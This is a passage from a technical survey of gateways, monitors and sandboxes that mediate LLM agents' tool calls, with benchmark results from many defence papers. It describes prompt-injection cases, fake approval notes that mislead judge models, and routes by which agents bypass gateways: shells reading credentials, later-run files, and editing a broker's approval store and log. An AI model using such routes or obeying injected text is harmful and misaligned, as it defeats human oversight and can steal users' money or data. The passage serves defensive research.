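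A separate table for each agent matters because different parts of a task need different permissions. Suppose one sub-agent runs tests and another edits the source code. An attacker makes the tests print an official-looking instruction to put a new signing key in an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow edits to source files, so the attack would succeed. CapScope blocks the edit because the sub-agent that reads the instruction can't write to any file.

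In the experiment, agents repaired five small Python programs, with injections in five different places and three trials of each combination:

| Permissions | Injected action carried out, of 75 runs | Repairs completed, of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
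| CapScope, one table per agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

CapScope prevented most of the attacks that a shared policy allowed, and it completed just as many repairs. The three attacks that still succeeded came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. They relied on permissions that were too broad or that the injected text had caused the system to pass on.

Refusals probably account for some of the extra time. The model attempted the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs, and did so repeatedly in 27 of them. Two of the seven repair failures occurred because the initial permissions left out a necessary edit. The experiment used one inexpensive model and small programs, and it didn't test confidentiality. CapScope lets every agent run commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the agent's permitted folders.

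### Allow, refuse, hold or substitute

A table of grants can only allow or refuse a request, but a gateway can also hold it until a person decides. It could do this if the merchant's invoice is for €2,300, slightly above the limit. In CapScope, the person's approval adds one new permission to the table, and the model can't approve its own request. SecureClaw ties the approval to the fingerprint, so approval for one payment can't be used for another.

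The experiments provide little evidence of how well people would decide which requests to approve. Bouras and colleagues switched human approval off, and Ma and Schmid had the test program automatically confirm requests that the policy already allowed.

The gateway can also substitute a safer action, such as saving the payment as a draft. It should tell the agent about the change, or the agent may report the invoice as paid. SecureClaw instead returns a hint from a fixed set, such as a suggestion to prepare a draft and ask for approval, and leaves the next step to the agent. In 50 cases from Agent Security Bench, a public set of attacks on agents, these hints reduced refusals from 30% to 8% and raised task completion from 70% to 86%. No attack succeeded with or without the hints. In 30 cases from another benchmark, the hints raised refusals from 60% to 67%, but also raised completion from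 40% to 67%.

### Carrying it out and recording it

After approval, the executor exchanges any references for the real data and calls the bank. SecureClaw rejects any approval that the executor has already used.

*Faramesh* stores each decision with the request's fingerprint, the policy version, the state's fingerprint and the time. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain after it. An investigator can rerun the decision with the same inputs and should get the same answer. The gateway should also record the bank's reply, or "unknown" if there was none.

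### Which policies can a gateway enforce?

Some policies are impossible to enforce by checking requests one at a time, however good the check is. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a gate that knows what has already happened and sees each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ray sets two requirements:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the policy.
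- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate lets every one through unchanged, at the moment the agent proposes it.

A gate that blocks everything is sound but useless, and transparency rules it out.

Ray's main theorem is that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognise violations. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. A daily spending limit is an example, and a gate can enforce it by keeping a running total and blocking any payment that would exceed the limit.

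"Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the policy is broken and the money is already gone. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. Ray proves that substitution adds no enforceable policies, so it doesn't help here.

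A complicated policy language can also make rules harder to check. Someone who writes a rule may want a program to check whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule if the language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Such a program does exist for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which is enough for spending limits.

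### When a model is the judge

The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to every question the policy raises. Enforcing a spending limit takes only arithmetic, but a rule such as "never e-mail personal information to a stranger" requires something that can recognise personal information, often another language model.

Such a judge can miss a violation or block a legitimate action. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, and for given information there is a best possible trade-off that no cleverer rule can beat. Small miss rates also add up. If an attacker makes H harmful attempts and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the chance that at least one succeeds is

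1 − (1 − β)^H

With a miss rate of 1% and 50 attempts, this is about 39%.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo. The calibration method chooses a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. With a target of 5%, the chosen thresholds made every judge block everything. This probably reflects the small sample more than the judges, since half of the 35 malicious examples is too few for the method to certify 5%. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

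An attacker can also write text for the judge to read, and a guarantee based on ordinary examples doesn't cover this. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 389 paired runs, a small judge stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when the judge was present. Tests on recorded requests can't reveal this effect, so the judge needs to be tested with a live agent.

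### Holding effects until more is known

A gateway can enforce more if it doesn't have to answer immediately. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine and puts a monitor on its connections to the user's files and the network. The monitor can release, refuse or defer an effect. A deferred file write goes into a copy of the folder that only the agent sees. A deferred network request waits at the boundary while the agent receives a placeholder reply and continues working. The monitor doesn't have to decide on a deferred effect until it is about to become irreversible.

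In one example, a setup guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody commits code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, and the monitor cannot yet determine what this one will do, so it holds the write. When the agent later commits code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy refuses that request, and the monitor discards the hook.

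The same method can enforce the rule about payments and confirmations. The gateway holds the payment until the agent also requests the confirmation, then releases both. Holding the payment gives up Ray's version of transparency, because a legitimate payment has to wait. It also works only if the agent can continue without the bank's real reply. When the agent needs the answer to a request, such as one to fetch a web page, Kairos has to decide immediately.

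Kairos first applies a fixed policy, which refuses any effect that a rule forbids. Otherwise, the policy releases the effect if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and any sensitive data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to a judge (GPT-4.1 in the experiments). The judge can release deferred effects but can't overrule a refusal. For the invoice agent, the policy could release a payment if the account number comes from the supplier records and defer it if the number appears only in an invoice.

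The monitor traces values by comparing text, so it can miss a secret that the agent has encoded. Hempel and colleagues therefore make weaker claims about the monitor's decisions than about the virtual machine, which should make every effect go through the monitor even if the agent is hostile. Their benchmark results don't test that containment, because the benchmarks use simulated tools and the tests used an adapter in place of the virtual machine.

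A strict version that refused every deferred effect completed 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Holding effects and using the judge raised completion to 85.1%, close to the undefended agent's 82.7%, while the rate of successful attacks stayed about the same. On a related benchmark, an attacker who rewrote injections to get past the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

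The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.15 to a network request. The judge uses 17.7% more tokens on ordinary tasks and 33.6% more under attack. Success rates fall more on long tasks, because an agent may build several steps on a placeholder. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

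Researchers have run several of these gates on AgentDojo's attacks. The agents and the test sets differ, so each row is best compared only with its own undefended agent:

| Gate | Agent model | Successful attacks, without → with gate | User tasks completed under attack, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 47.2% → 56.6% |
| *Faramesh*, run by Ma and Schmid | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 22.9% | 47.2% → 47.7% |
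| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| Ray's small judge | A model with 7 billion parameters | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% |

SecureClaw and Kairos helped their agents finish more tasks. An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, but an agent whose injected request is refused can return to it. Ray's judge made its agent finish fewer tasks because it blocked almost four-fifths of all calls. Ma and Schmid wrote the policies for the *Faramesh* test, so its weak result may be due to those policies as much as to the design.

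### A proof for every call

The strictest gateway of this kind, the Airlock, makes the agent prove that each action is acceptable (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026, *Proof-Carrying Contracts*). People write a contract stating what must remain true, and the agent attaches a mathematical proof to every tool call. The Airlock runs the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

The Airlock itself works out what the agent must prove. Let C be the contract's condition, for example that total spending stays within €10,000. Each tool has a model D, which lists every state that a call might lead to, including states partway through. The agent may not see everything, so its proof must cover every state s that fits what it can see and satisfies C. For each such s and the call's input i, it must prove

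D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′) for every state s′

The gateway must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because any statement about all outcomes is true when there are none.

Suppose the company has a limit of €10,000 and has committed €8,000, and the bank may charge a fee of up to €10. If the agent pays the merchant €1,240, simple arithmetic proves that the total can't exceed €9,250. A payment of €2,000 could bring the total to €10,010, so there is no proof that it stays within the limit, even if the bank would have charged nothing.

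In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 from a model that both sides chose in advance. The hotel gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. Later, the agent receives an injected e-mail with instructions to send the family's passport to a stranger. The agent can't prove that either action respects the contract, so the Airlock refuses both without having to recognise the commission or the injection.

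The agent has to find the proof, and the Airlock only has to check it, which can be much easier. A contract can therefore include conditions that no program could decide in general. But the Airlock also refuses safe actions when the agent can't find a proof, so it isn't transparent in Ray's sense.

Searching for a proof also lengthens the time between check and use, during which the world may change. The Airlock runs a control routine at intervals. The agent's proof must remain valid after up to n runs, and then the approval expires. This proof therefore has to allow for changes in the accounts, unlike SecureClaw's fingerprint, which keeps the request the same.

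Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem depends on seven assumptions, including that the tool models are accurate and that the contract expresses what people want. For example, if a travel contract doesn't require matching dates, the agent could book a trip that satisfies the contract but is useless. They report no measurements of proof-search time, checking time or refusals, though they say an evaluation should cover all three.

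The seventh assumption is isolation, which means the agent can affect the world only through the Airlock. The proofs can't replace this assumption, because each one concerns only what the requested call will do. Suppose the agent also has the bank password and transfers another €5,000 while the approved payment is running. If the Airlock's records miss the extra transfer, they still show spending below €10,000 while the account has lost more than €14,000. The tool's model could allow for anything the agent might do on its own, but then no payment would be provably safe.

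Ciliberto and colleagues therefore keep the agent in a sandbox without the credentials or network access, except to its model provider if the contract permits that. The sandbox removes the bypass from the reference graph.

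## When can a request that the gateway approves still do harm?

Suppose the sandbox holds and every path in the reference graph from agent code to the bank runs through the gateway. The gateway then checks every payment, but it may approve the wrong one, so the company can still pay a thief.

Let E be the set of effects that happen, P the set that the gateway approves, and W the set that the company has authorised. Complete mediation means

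E ⊆ P

and correct authorisation means

P ⊆ W

The company wants E ⊆ W, so it needs both E ⊆ P and P ⊆ W. Closures, compartments and sandboxes help to establish E ⊆ P but not P ⊆ W, which depends on the gateway's rules and the information those rules use. The main objection to request-only designs is that they solve the easier problem, E ⊆ P, and leave P ⊆ W open.

### A gateway that believes the arguments

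A gateway can become a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did. The gateway holds `bank`, and the agent names a payee taken from an invoice. If the gateway approves every well-formed payment request, whoever wrote the invoice can use the gateway's authority to direct payments.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this fault in three packages that developers use to build agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit, from June 2026, asked whether any code compares the actual arguments of a tool call with a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the comparison fails. None of the three does this by default. They do let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, which the audit calls capability gating. (The tools are names on a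 list, so these are not capabilities in Miller's sense.)

Reduced to its core, the default code in LangChain and LlamaIndex does this with a tool call:

```
tool = tools_by_name[call.name]
tool.run(call.args)
```

LangChain usually also checks that the arguments have the right types, but a thief's account number has the same type as a merchant's. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict which actions are available and what the access key permits. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and currency the model supplies. The audit covered only the toolkit's public code, so Stripe's own servers may run further checks.

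Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the fault by giving LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call, and the mock payment system recorded the new account. A test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the output was fixed, these tests show what the frameworks do with a bad call but not how often a model makes one. In a separate comparison of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average and the flagship models in 19%.

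The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate checks that its policy covers the tool, that restricted arguments have permitted values, that any amount is below a ceiling, and that calls that must not run twice carry a key to prevent repetition. It refused all 48 hand-written attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again.

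The list of verified accounts must come from somewhere the model can't influence, even indirectly. If the list comes from supplier records that the invoice agent can update, a forged letter about "our new bank details" can lead the agent to add the thief's account, and a later payment request will match the list. A list of permitted values also can't show whether the company owes the money. ScopeGate keeps no running total, so it can't enforce a daily limit.

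A gateway that serves several agents can also become a confused deputy, using its own authority to carry out a request that the agent has no authority to make. For example, if a gateway can pay both suppliers and salaries but checks only whether it is able to make a payment, the invoice agent can use it to pay a salary. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that capabilities solve this problem for a single call, but a program that carries out many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. It therefore limits each later step to authority that the original request had. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly limits an agent to the authority that everyone in the chain of delegation shares. The gateway therefore has to identify which agent sent a request and for whom. Giving each agent its own proxy is a simple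 way to do this.

### Permission that outlasts the job

A permission that is appropriate when the gateway grants it may stop being appropriate later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws a permission when the work that justified it ends.

In the main example, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. A task contract that people write beforehand gives the agent the API file and its tests from the start, lets it request the serialization file, and forbids it to read `notes/packaging.md`.

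PORTICO distinguishes a request option from an executable capability. The option lets the agent ask for the serialization file, but choosing it doesn't open the file. If a rule in the task contract matches the request, PORTICO creates live handles, which are references that it looks up in its own table. Each handle works for one file, one kind of effect and one episode of work. From the next turn, the agent can use the handles to read and edit the file.

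When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the episode. It removes the handles from the tools the agent sees and refuses any call that uses an old one. The agent may remember a file's name, but the name gives no access. Only trusted events, such as a test run that PORTICO started or a person's approval, can close or reopen an episode. If the model writes that it has finished a subgoal, PORTICO only logs the sentence.

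Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the file again after the episode closed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the copy allowed them all. In six scripted tests of forbidden writes through old handles, PORTICO executed none and the copy executed all six. The two systems differed in the same way when a live model followed a planted instruction to reuse a handle for file writes, changes to version control and network messages.

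The copy couldn't refuse an old handle, so these scores mainly confirm that PORTICO's revocation works. They don't measure how often an agent in ordinary use would misuse an old permission, but they do show why a good record proves little, since the two systems had looked the same until the episode closed.

Revocation also reduces the number of tasks completed. On tasks that needed temporary access, PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, it finished 31 of 42, while a version without revocation finished all 42. Some task contracts closed the episode too early, and some models did not request access again.

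PORTICO recorded no forbidden effects in any of the main test suites, but the task contract that set the rules was also the standard for scoring the results. If the people who write the contract grant too much, PORTICO will allow requests that should have been blocked.

A request-only gateway can have this fault without issuing any handles. Suppose somebody lets the invoice agent pay one new supplier for an urgent repair, and the entry allowing this stays in the gateway's table afterwards. An injected instruction in a later invoice could then use that entry. The gateway should store an end condition with each temporary entry and check that condition immediately before the payment. Otherwise it has the fault that Stefan and Mitchell found in the revocable forwarder. PORTICO avoids this in its tests by handling one request at a time.

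### A secret read in one call and sent in another

Two harmless requests can do harm together. Suppose the invoice agent may read suppliers' price lists and e-mail suppliers. It reads a price list from the paper merchant's rival, and later mentions those prices when it e-mails the merchant about a late delivery. Both requests satisfy the rules, because reading the list is part of the job and the merchant is a permitted recipient. To catch the leak, the gateway would have to track where the text of the e-mail came from.

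*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether teams of agents respect limits on their authority, includes an example. A user asked for an audit of sensitive data in a queue of customer-support tickets. Three agents called a tool that notifies an outside compliance office. Two wrote the findings into the message, and the third passed only the number of a draft that contained the same findings. A gateway that checks only tool names would treat the three calls identically. A gateway that searches the message for sensitive text would still miss the findings in the third call unless it opened the draft.

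Security researchers have long handled such cases by labelling data and making the labels follow it. In 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL applied this method to individual values in AI agents, building on an earlier proposal by Willison. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs. An injection can therefore alter a value in the plan but can't add a step.

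Altering a value may be enough. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example that comes down to this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting")
```

An attacker who wrote the e-mail can make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. CaMeL runs the plan in an interpreter that labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Because `address` came from `email`, it inherits the label "untrusted". Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks the labels and can reject an untrusted recipient or prompt the user. In the price list example, the text's label would not list the paper merchant as a permitted reader, and a summary of the text would inherit that label.

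CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes its definition: "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships". Unlike a capability in Miller's sense, such a label gives nobody any power, and it often takes power away because it can stop the program from sending the value. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper does a similar job through types.

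Later work extends CaMeL to cases that its labels or policies don't cover. When one agent delegates to another, it may copy a value into an ordinary sentence of instructions, and the label is lost. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) passes such values separately with their labels attached, and keeps untrusted data out of the second agent's instructions. Nikolaou and colleagues address rules about a whole task, such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". Ray proved that a gate that checks one request at a time can't enforce this rule. But CaMeL's plan exists before any tool runs, so their system can check every path through it and send a faulty plan back for repair. Because the system simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

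Somebody still has to write the policies. Willison reports that CaMeL's designers list this as a limitation, along with the risk that people who are asked for approval too often will start approving everything.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tries to avoid some of this burden by leaving the agent's design alone and making two checks on each call just before it runs. The path check compares each argument with values the agent has already received and graphs where the data came from. If protected data or untrusted text leads to an unsafe effect, the proposed fix is to cut the path, usually by blocking the call. The effect check works out what the user's request authorises, including the resources, arguments and budget, and compares this with what the call would do.

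They ran PACE and CaMeL on AgentDojo with three models. The attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks on each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence / CaMeL / PACE | Useful work (benchmark's score): no defence / CaMeL / PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 0.3% / 0.0% | 62.6% / 35.1% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 28.1% / 5.1% | 75.7% / 60.0% / 75.3% |
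| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% / 36.1% / 8.1% | 73.8% / 57.0% / 72.1% |

PACE did better than CaMeL on both measures, but PACE's designers set up the version of CaMeL used in the comparison. On another benchmark, that version scored zero for useful work with two of the three models, so some of CaMeL's poor results may be due to a bad fit with the tests.

An ablation on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model is more informative. On the AgentDojo cases, either check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero. However, the agent's score for useful work fell from 76.8% without a defence to 13.6% with the path check alone and 64.6% with the effect check alone. On the PASB benchmark, 31% of attacks got past the path check and none got past the effect check. Li and colleagues credit most of the security to the effect check. In the version they tested, the effect check can restore a call that the path check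 has blocked, but the guarantee about separating data then no longer holds.

This probably reflects the design of the benchmarks more than the value of data tracking. Most benchmark attacks try to make the agent do something the user never asked for, such as paying a stranger, which an effect check is well suited to catch. Tracking matters more for the e-mail to the paper merchant, because it goes to a permitted recipient for a permitted purpose. PACE recognises exact copies of a protected value and a fixed set of re-encodings, but it misses paraphrases, translations and secrets sent in pieces, so it could miss "another supplier charges about a tenth less". CaMeL would catch that sentence if the quarantined model had written it from the price list, because the label depends on the data used to write the sentence, not on its wording. The drawback is that the model that plans the work never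 sees the data.

### Tools that do more than their descriptions

The gateway's rules describe what a tool is supposed to do. If `bank.transfer` also e-mails a receipt to an address printed on the invoice, the gateway lets that e-mail through when it approves the payment. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) names two forms of this problem in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP): code that doesn't do what the description promises, and code with side effects that the description leaves out.

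*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a gate that relies on such descriptions. For each tool, the gate reads a contract that lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate finds the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence. If the user wants a summary of an e-mail, the gate hides `send_email`, which doesn't help to produce the summary.

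Relabelling `send_email` as low-risk doesn't make the gate select it, because the tool is still irrelevant to the goal. But if an attacker alters the tool's contract to state that it produces the summary in one step, the gate selects `send_email`, and an agent that obeys injected text will call it.

Their defence, ContractGuard, makes three checks. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares each remaining contract with a trusted reference copy and, after a tool runs, discards any result the contract didn't declare. Iyer and Babu tried every combination of alterations in their simulation, 256 for each of eight dangerous tools. With only the first two checks, at least one alteration succeeded for seven of the tools, and the eighth was legitimately available anyway. With all three checks, none succeeded. Six commercial and open models behaved as the simulation predicted.

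The search is exhaustive, which is stronger than sampling, but it covers only a small symbolic world. In that world, a tool only changes some variables, so discarding an undeclared result undoes the tool's effect. A real tool may already have sent an e-mail, which discarding the result can't undo. ContractGuard stops a false result from enabling further calls, but it can't reverse the first effect. It also offers no protection if the attacker can alter the reference copy.

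A correctly signed tool can still contain harmful code. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. It extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to a permitted outside service, but hidden code keeps documents from earlier calls. When the agent submits an invoice, the tool's message to the service also includes a salary sheet from an earlier call. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and addresses a tool can reach, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed this leak in every trial. A tool that secretly keeps data can also defeat CaMeL, because CaMeL labels a tool's reply mainly by the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. In one test, CaMeL labelled a reply as public although the tool had included data from an earlier call.

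They limit the data that the tool can access. Each call runs in fresh copies of the tool that have never held user data, and each copy receives only the documents that may be sent to its destination. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under other defences. The method doesn't cover timing, or harmful commands to a permitted destination. If a gateway ran its executors this way, the tool that sends invoices out for text extraction would never hold a salary sheet.

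Tools also change after someone has approved them. The conference paper *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027; released in November 2026) describes a change to Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` parameter, which names the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update counted as compatible. But the agent could now choose the shell, and a rule about safe commands for one shell may not hold for another.

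SchemaCaps keeps an old approval only if the update gives the agent no new choices. Let S be the old schema (the formal description of the tool's arguments), S′ the new one and K the arguments that carry authority. Write π_K[S] for all the combinations of values that S allows those arguments to take. The approval survives if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

and otherwise the tool waits until the user approves it again. By default SchemaCaps counts every argument as part of K, so an attacker gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

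Ameur and colleagues found 580 compatible schema changes in 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, and 412 of these changes widened the schema. Hand-checking confirmed that at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Two packages accounted for most of these cases. They also examined eight clients and scanners. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks for approval again when a schema widens.

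Over 21 months of releases, SchemaCaps would have prompted the user 645 times about existing tools, compared with 1,197 times for a rule that prompts after every schema change. But SchemaCaps can't detect when a tool's new version does something different with the same arguments.

The invoice gateway has some protection against widening because `handle` copies only the payee and the amount. If the bank's software gains an optional `notify_url` argument, the agent cannot set it. A general-purpose gateway that forwards every argument its tools accept would pass the new argument through.

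### Is a fallible gateway still worth building?

Defenders of mediation can reply that somebody has to make these decisions anyway, and that a gateway puts them in one place where people can correct them. The remedies above support this, since ScopeGate, PORTICO and PACE all examine calls at a point the agent can't avoid, and their guarantees don't cover calls that take another route.

Their designers' mistakes also support the reply. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment of NaN, a special numeric value ("not a number"), because the test "is this above the ceiling?" is false for NaN. ContractGuard at first missed an attacker who kept a valid signature but emptied a tool's list of required authorisations. A version of SchemaCaps shown to reviewers silently accepted 27 of the 330 widening changes in a test set. In each case, one repair to the shared check covered every tool. If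 the NaN mistake had been in the separate checks of Claude Code's 43 tools, somebody would have had to look for it in each one.

A mistake in a shared rule affects every request until somebody notices it. Fixing the rule doesn't recover money that has already left the account. The gateway can limit the loss by holding unusual payments and capping the daily total, even when the payments pass every other check.

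Some of these faults can't be corrected at the gateway. A better rule about payments won't reveal what hidden code in the bank's software does, so the executor needs its own isolation. Asking a person about every doubtful case only moves the decision to somebody who may be tired of answering. The reply is a good reason to build the gateway, but it gives little reason to trust a payment just because the gateway approved it.

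## Which routes to a side effect lie outside the proxy?

The last section assumed that agent code can reach the bank only through the gateway. Suppose somebody gives the invoice agent a shell so that it can convert scanned invoices to text. If the shell can read a configuration file that holds the bank credentials, a short script can log in to the bank and move the money. Even a payment proxy with no faults can't prevent this, because the script never uses it.

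The reference graph doesn't show this path because it contains only the objects inside one program. A graph of the whole machine also needs nodes for files, processes, network addresses and credentials. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes a trusted layer between agents and their resources, lists the arrows a designer must remove: credentials within the agent's reach, direct connections to tools, and direct paths to files or databases. If any of these remains, mediation is incomplete, no matter how narrow the official interface is.

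An agent can bypass the gateway even when no attacker is steering it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent runtimes to an external authorisation gateway but left the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway.

### What a shell can still reach

One remedy is to remove the dangerous tools from the agent's list. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, estimated how much this achieves for one commercial coding agent. The agent listed every tool it had in a single session and classified each by its effects. It found 143 tools, 43 visible at the start and 100 that appeared only after a search.

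Takashita sorted the effects into ten kinds. For each kind, he worked out whether the agent could still cause the effect after losing every tool that declared it, except the shell:

| Kind of effect | Tools that declare it | Still possible through the shell? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 6 | Yes |
| Start a process | 4 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 7 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 8 | Yes |
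| Read secrets in the environment | 1 (the shell) | Yes |
| Change an external service | 40 | No |
| Publish something | 10 | No |
| Contact a person | 11 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | No |
| Act at a future time | 5 | No |

The last five effects need a credential, such as an identity for sending messages, and the shell didn't have one. If the environment had contained a mail password, the shell could probably have contacted people too. Removing only the shell would have prevented only the reading of secrets, because other tools could still cause the other kinds of effect. A designer therefore has to remove the shell as well as the named tools, or keep the shell and restrict the process it runs in.

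The inventory covers one session and omits the permission checks that the harness applied to individual calls. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions. The numbers could easily differ for another agent, but any unrestricted shell can write files and start processes, so a deny-list of tool names will have the same weakness.

Lists of forbidden names fail in ordinary programs too. Takashita had a trading application in which an AI component was not supposed to place orders. Its tests searched one source file for forbidden names such as `place_order`, but that name appeared nowhere in the program, and the functions that bought and sold were not on the list. Takashita replaced the search with a tool that follows function calls from each entry point and reports any dangerous function that the entry point can reach without permission. He then planted eight faults in a copy of the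 program. The name search caught two, and the new tool caught all eight.

Following calls also misses some routes. When Takashita ran the tool on a second application, it first found only three of the 11 entry points that led to dangerous functions, because it didn't recognise two of the ways that program made calls. Takashita fixed both problems in an afternoon, but nobody would have noticed them on the first application.

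### The process around the agent

A shell can do whatever the operating system lets its process do. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) applies the request-only idea to the agent's whole process. Its macOS prototype, ZTAC, runs a coding agent in a kernel-enforced sandbox. The agent's process can load its own code, read its own signing key and connect to one local socket, which leads to a trusted broker. It can't open network connections or start other programs, and it has to ask the broker even to read the project it is working on. The socket serves as the proxy and the broker as the gateway.

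Commey wrote 74 attacks, assuming that the attacker already controls everything in the agent's process. After each attack, a test program checked files, service logs and the code repository to see whether the attacker had succeeded, regardless of the broker's response. In ten direct attacks, the agent's process acted without sending a request to the broker.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Direct attacks that succeeded, of 10 |
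|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 10 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 10 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around each command | 56 | 10 |
| ZTAC's broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 | 10 |
| All of ZTAC | 2 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that a good gateway helps little against a process that can bypass it. The broker stopped or held all but two of the attacks that passed through it, but none of the direct attacks. The agent's process read private files, opened its own connections and started a shell. It also edited the broker's store of approvals and truncated the broker's log.

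The third row resembles the sandboxes in many deployed coding agents, which confine the commands an agent runs but not the agent's own process.

With all of ZTAC in place, the broker and the sandboxes blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review. Two attacks succeeded by sending a disguised secret through the broker to a permitted address, so they belong with the wrongly approved requests in the last section. The protection from holding requests depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

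An approved request can also open a new route. If the broker runs a test script for the agent, the script can cause effects without going through the broker. ZTAC therefore runs every program the broker starts inside a second sandbox, built from the broker's file rules. These programs can't use the network or start further processes. When Commey removed the file rules from the second sandbox, seven more attacks succeeded.

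### Files that somebody else runs later

A bypass can also take effect after the agent has stopped. For example, a coding agent may use its permitted access to write a file in its project folder. The developer's editor or version-control program later runs that file outside any sandbox around the agent, with all of the developer's authority.

Commey included eight attacks of this kind. All eight succeeded against the sandbox around commands, because the agent only had to write a file in a folder where writing was allowed. ZTAC blocked three and held five for review. Its rules cover the kinds of file that common developer tools run automatically, and somebody has to add a rule whenever a tool introduces a new kind.

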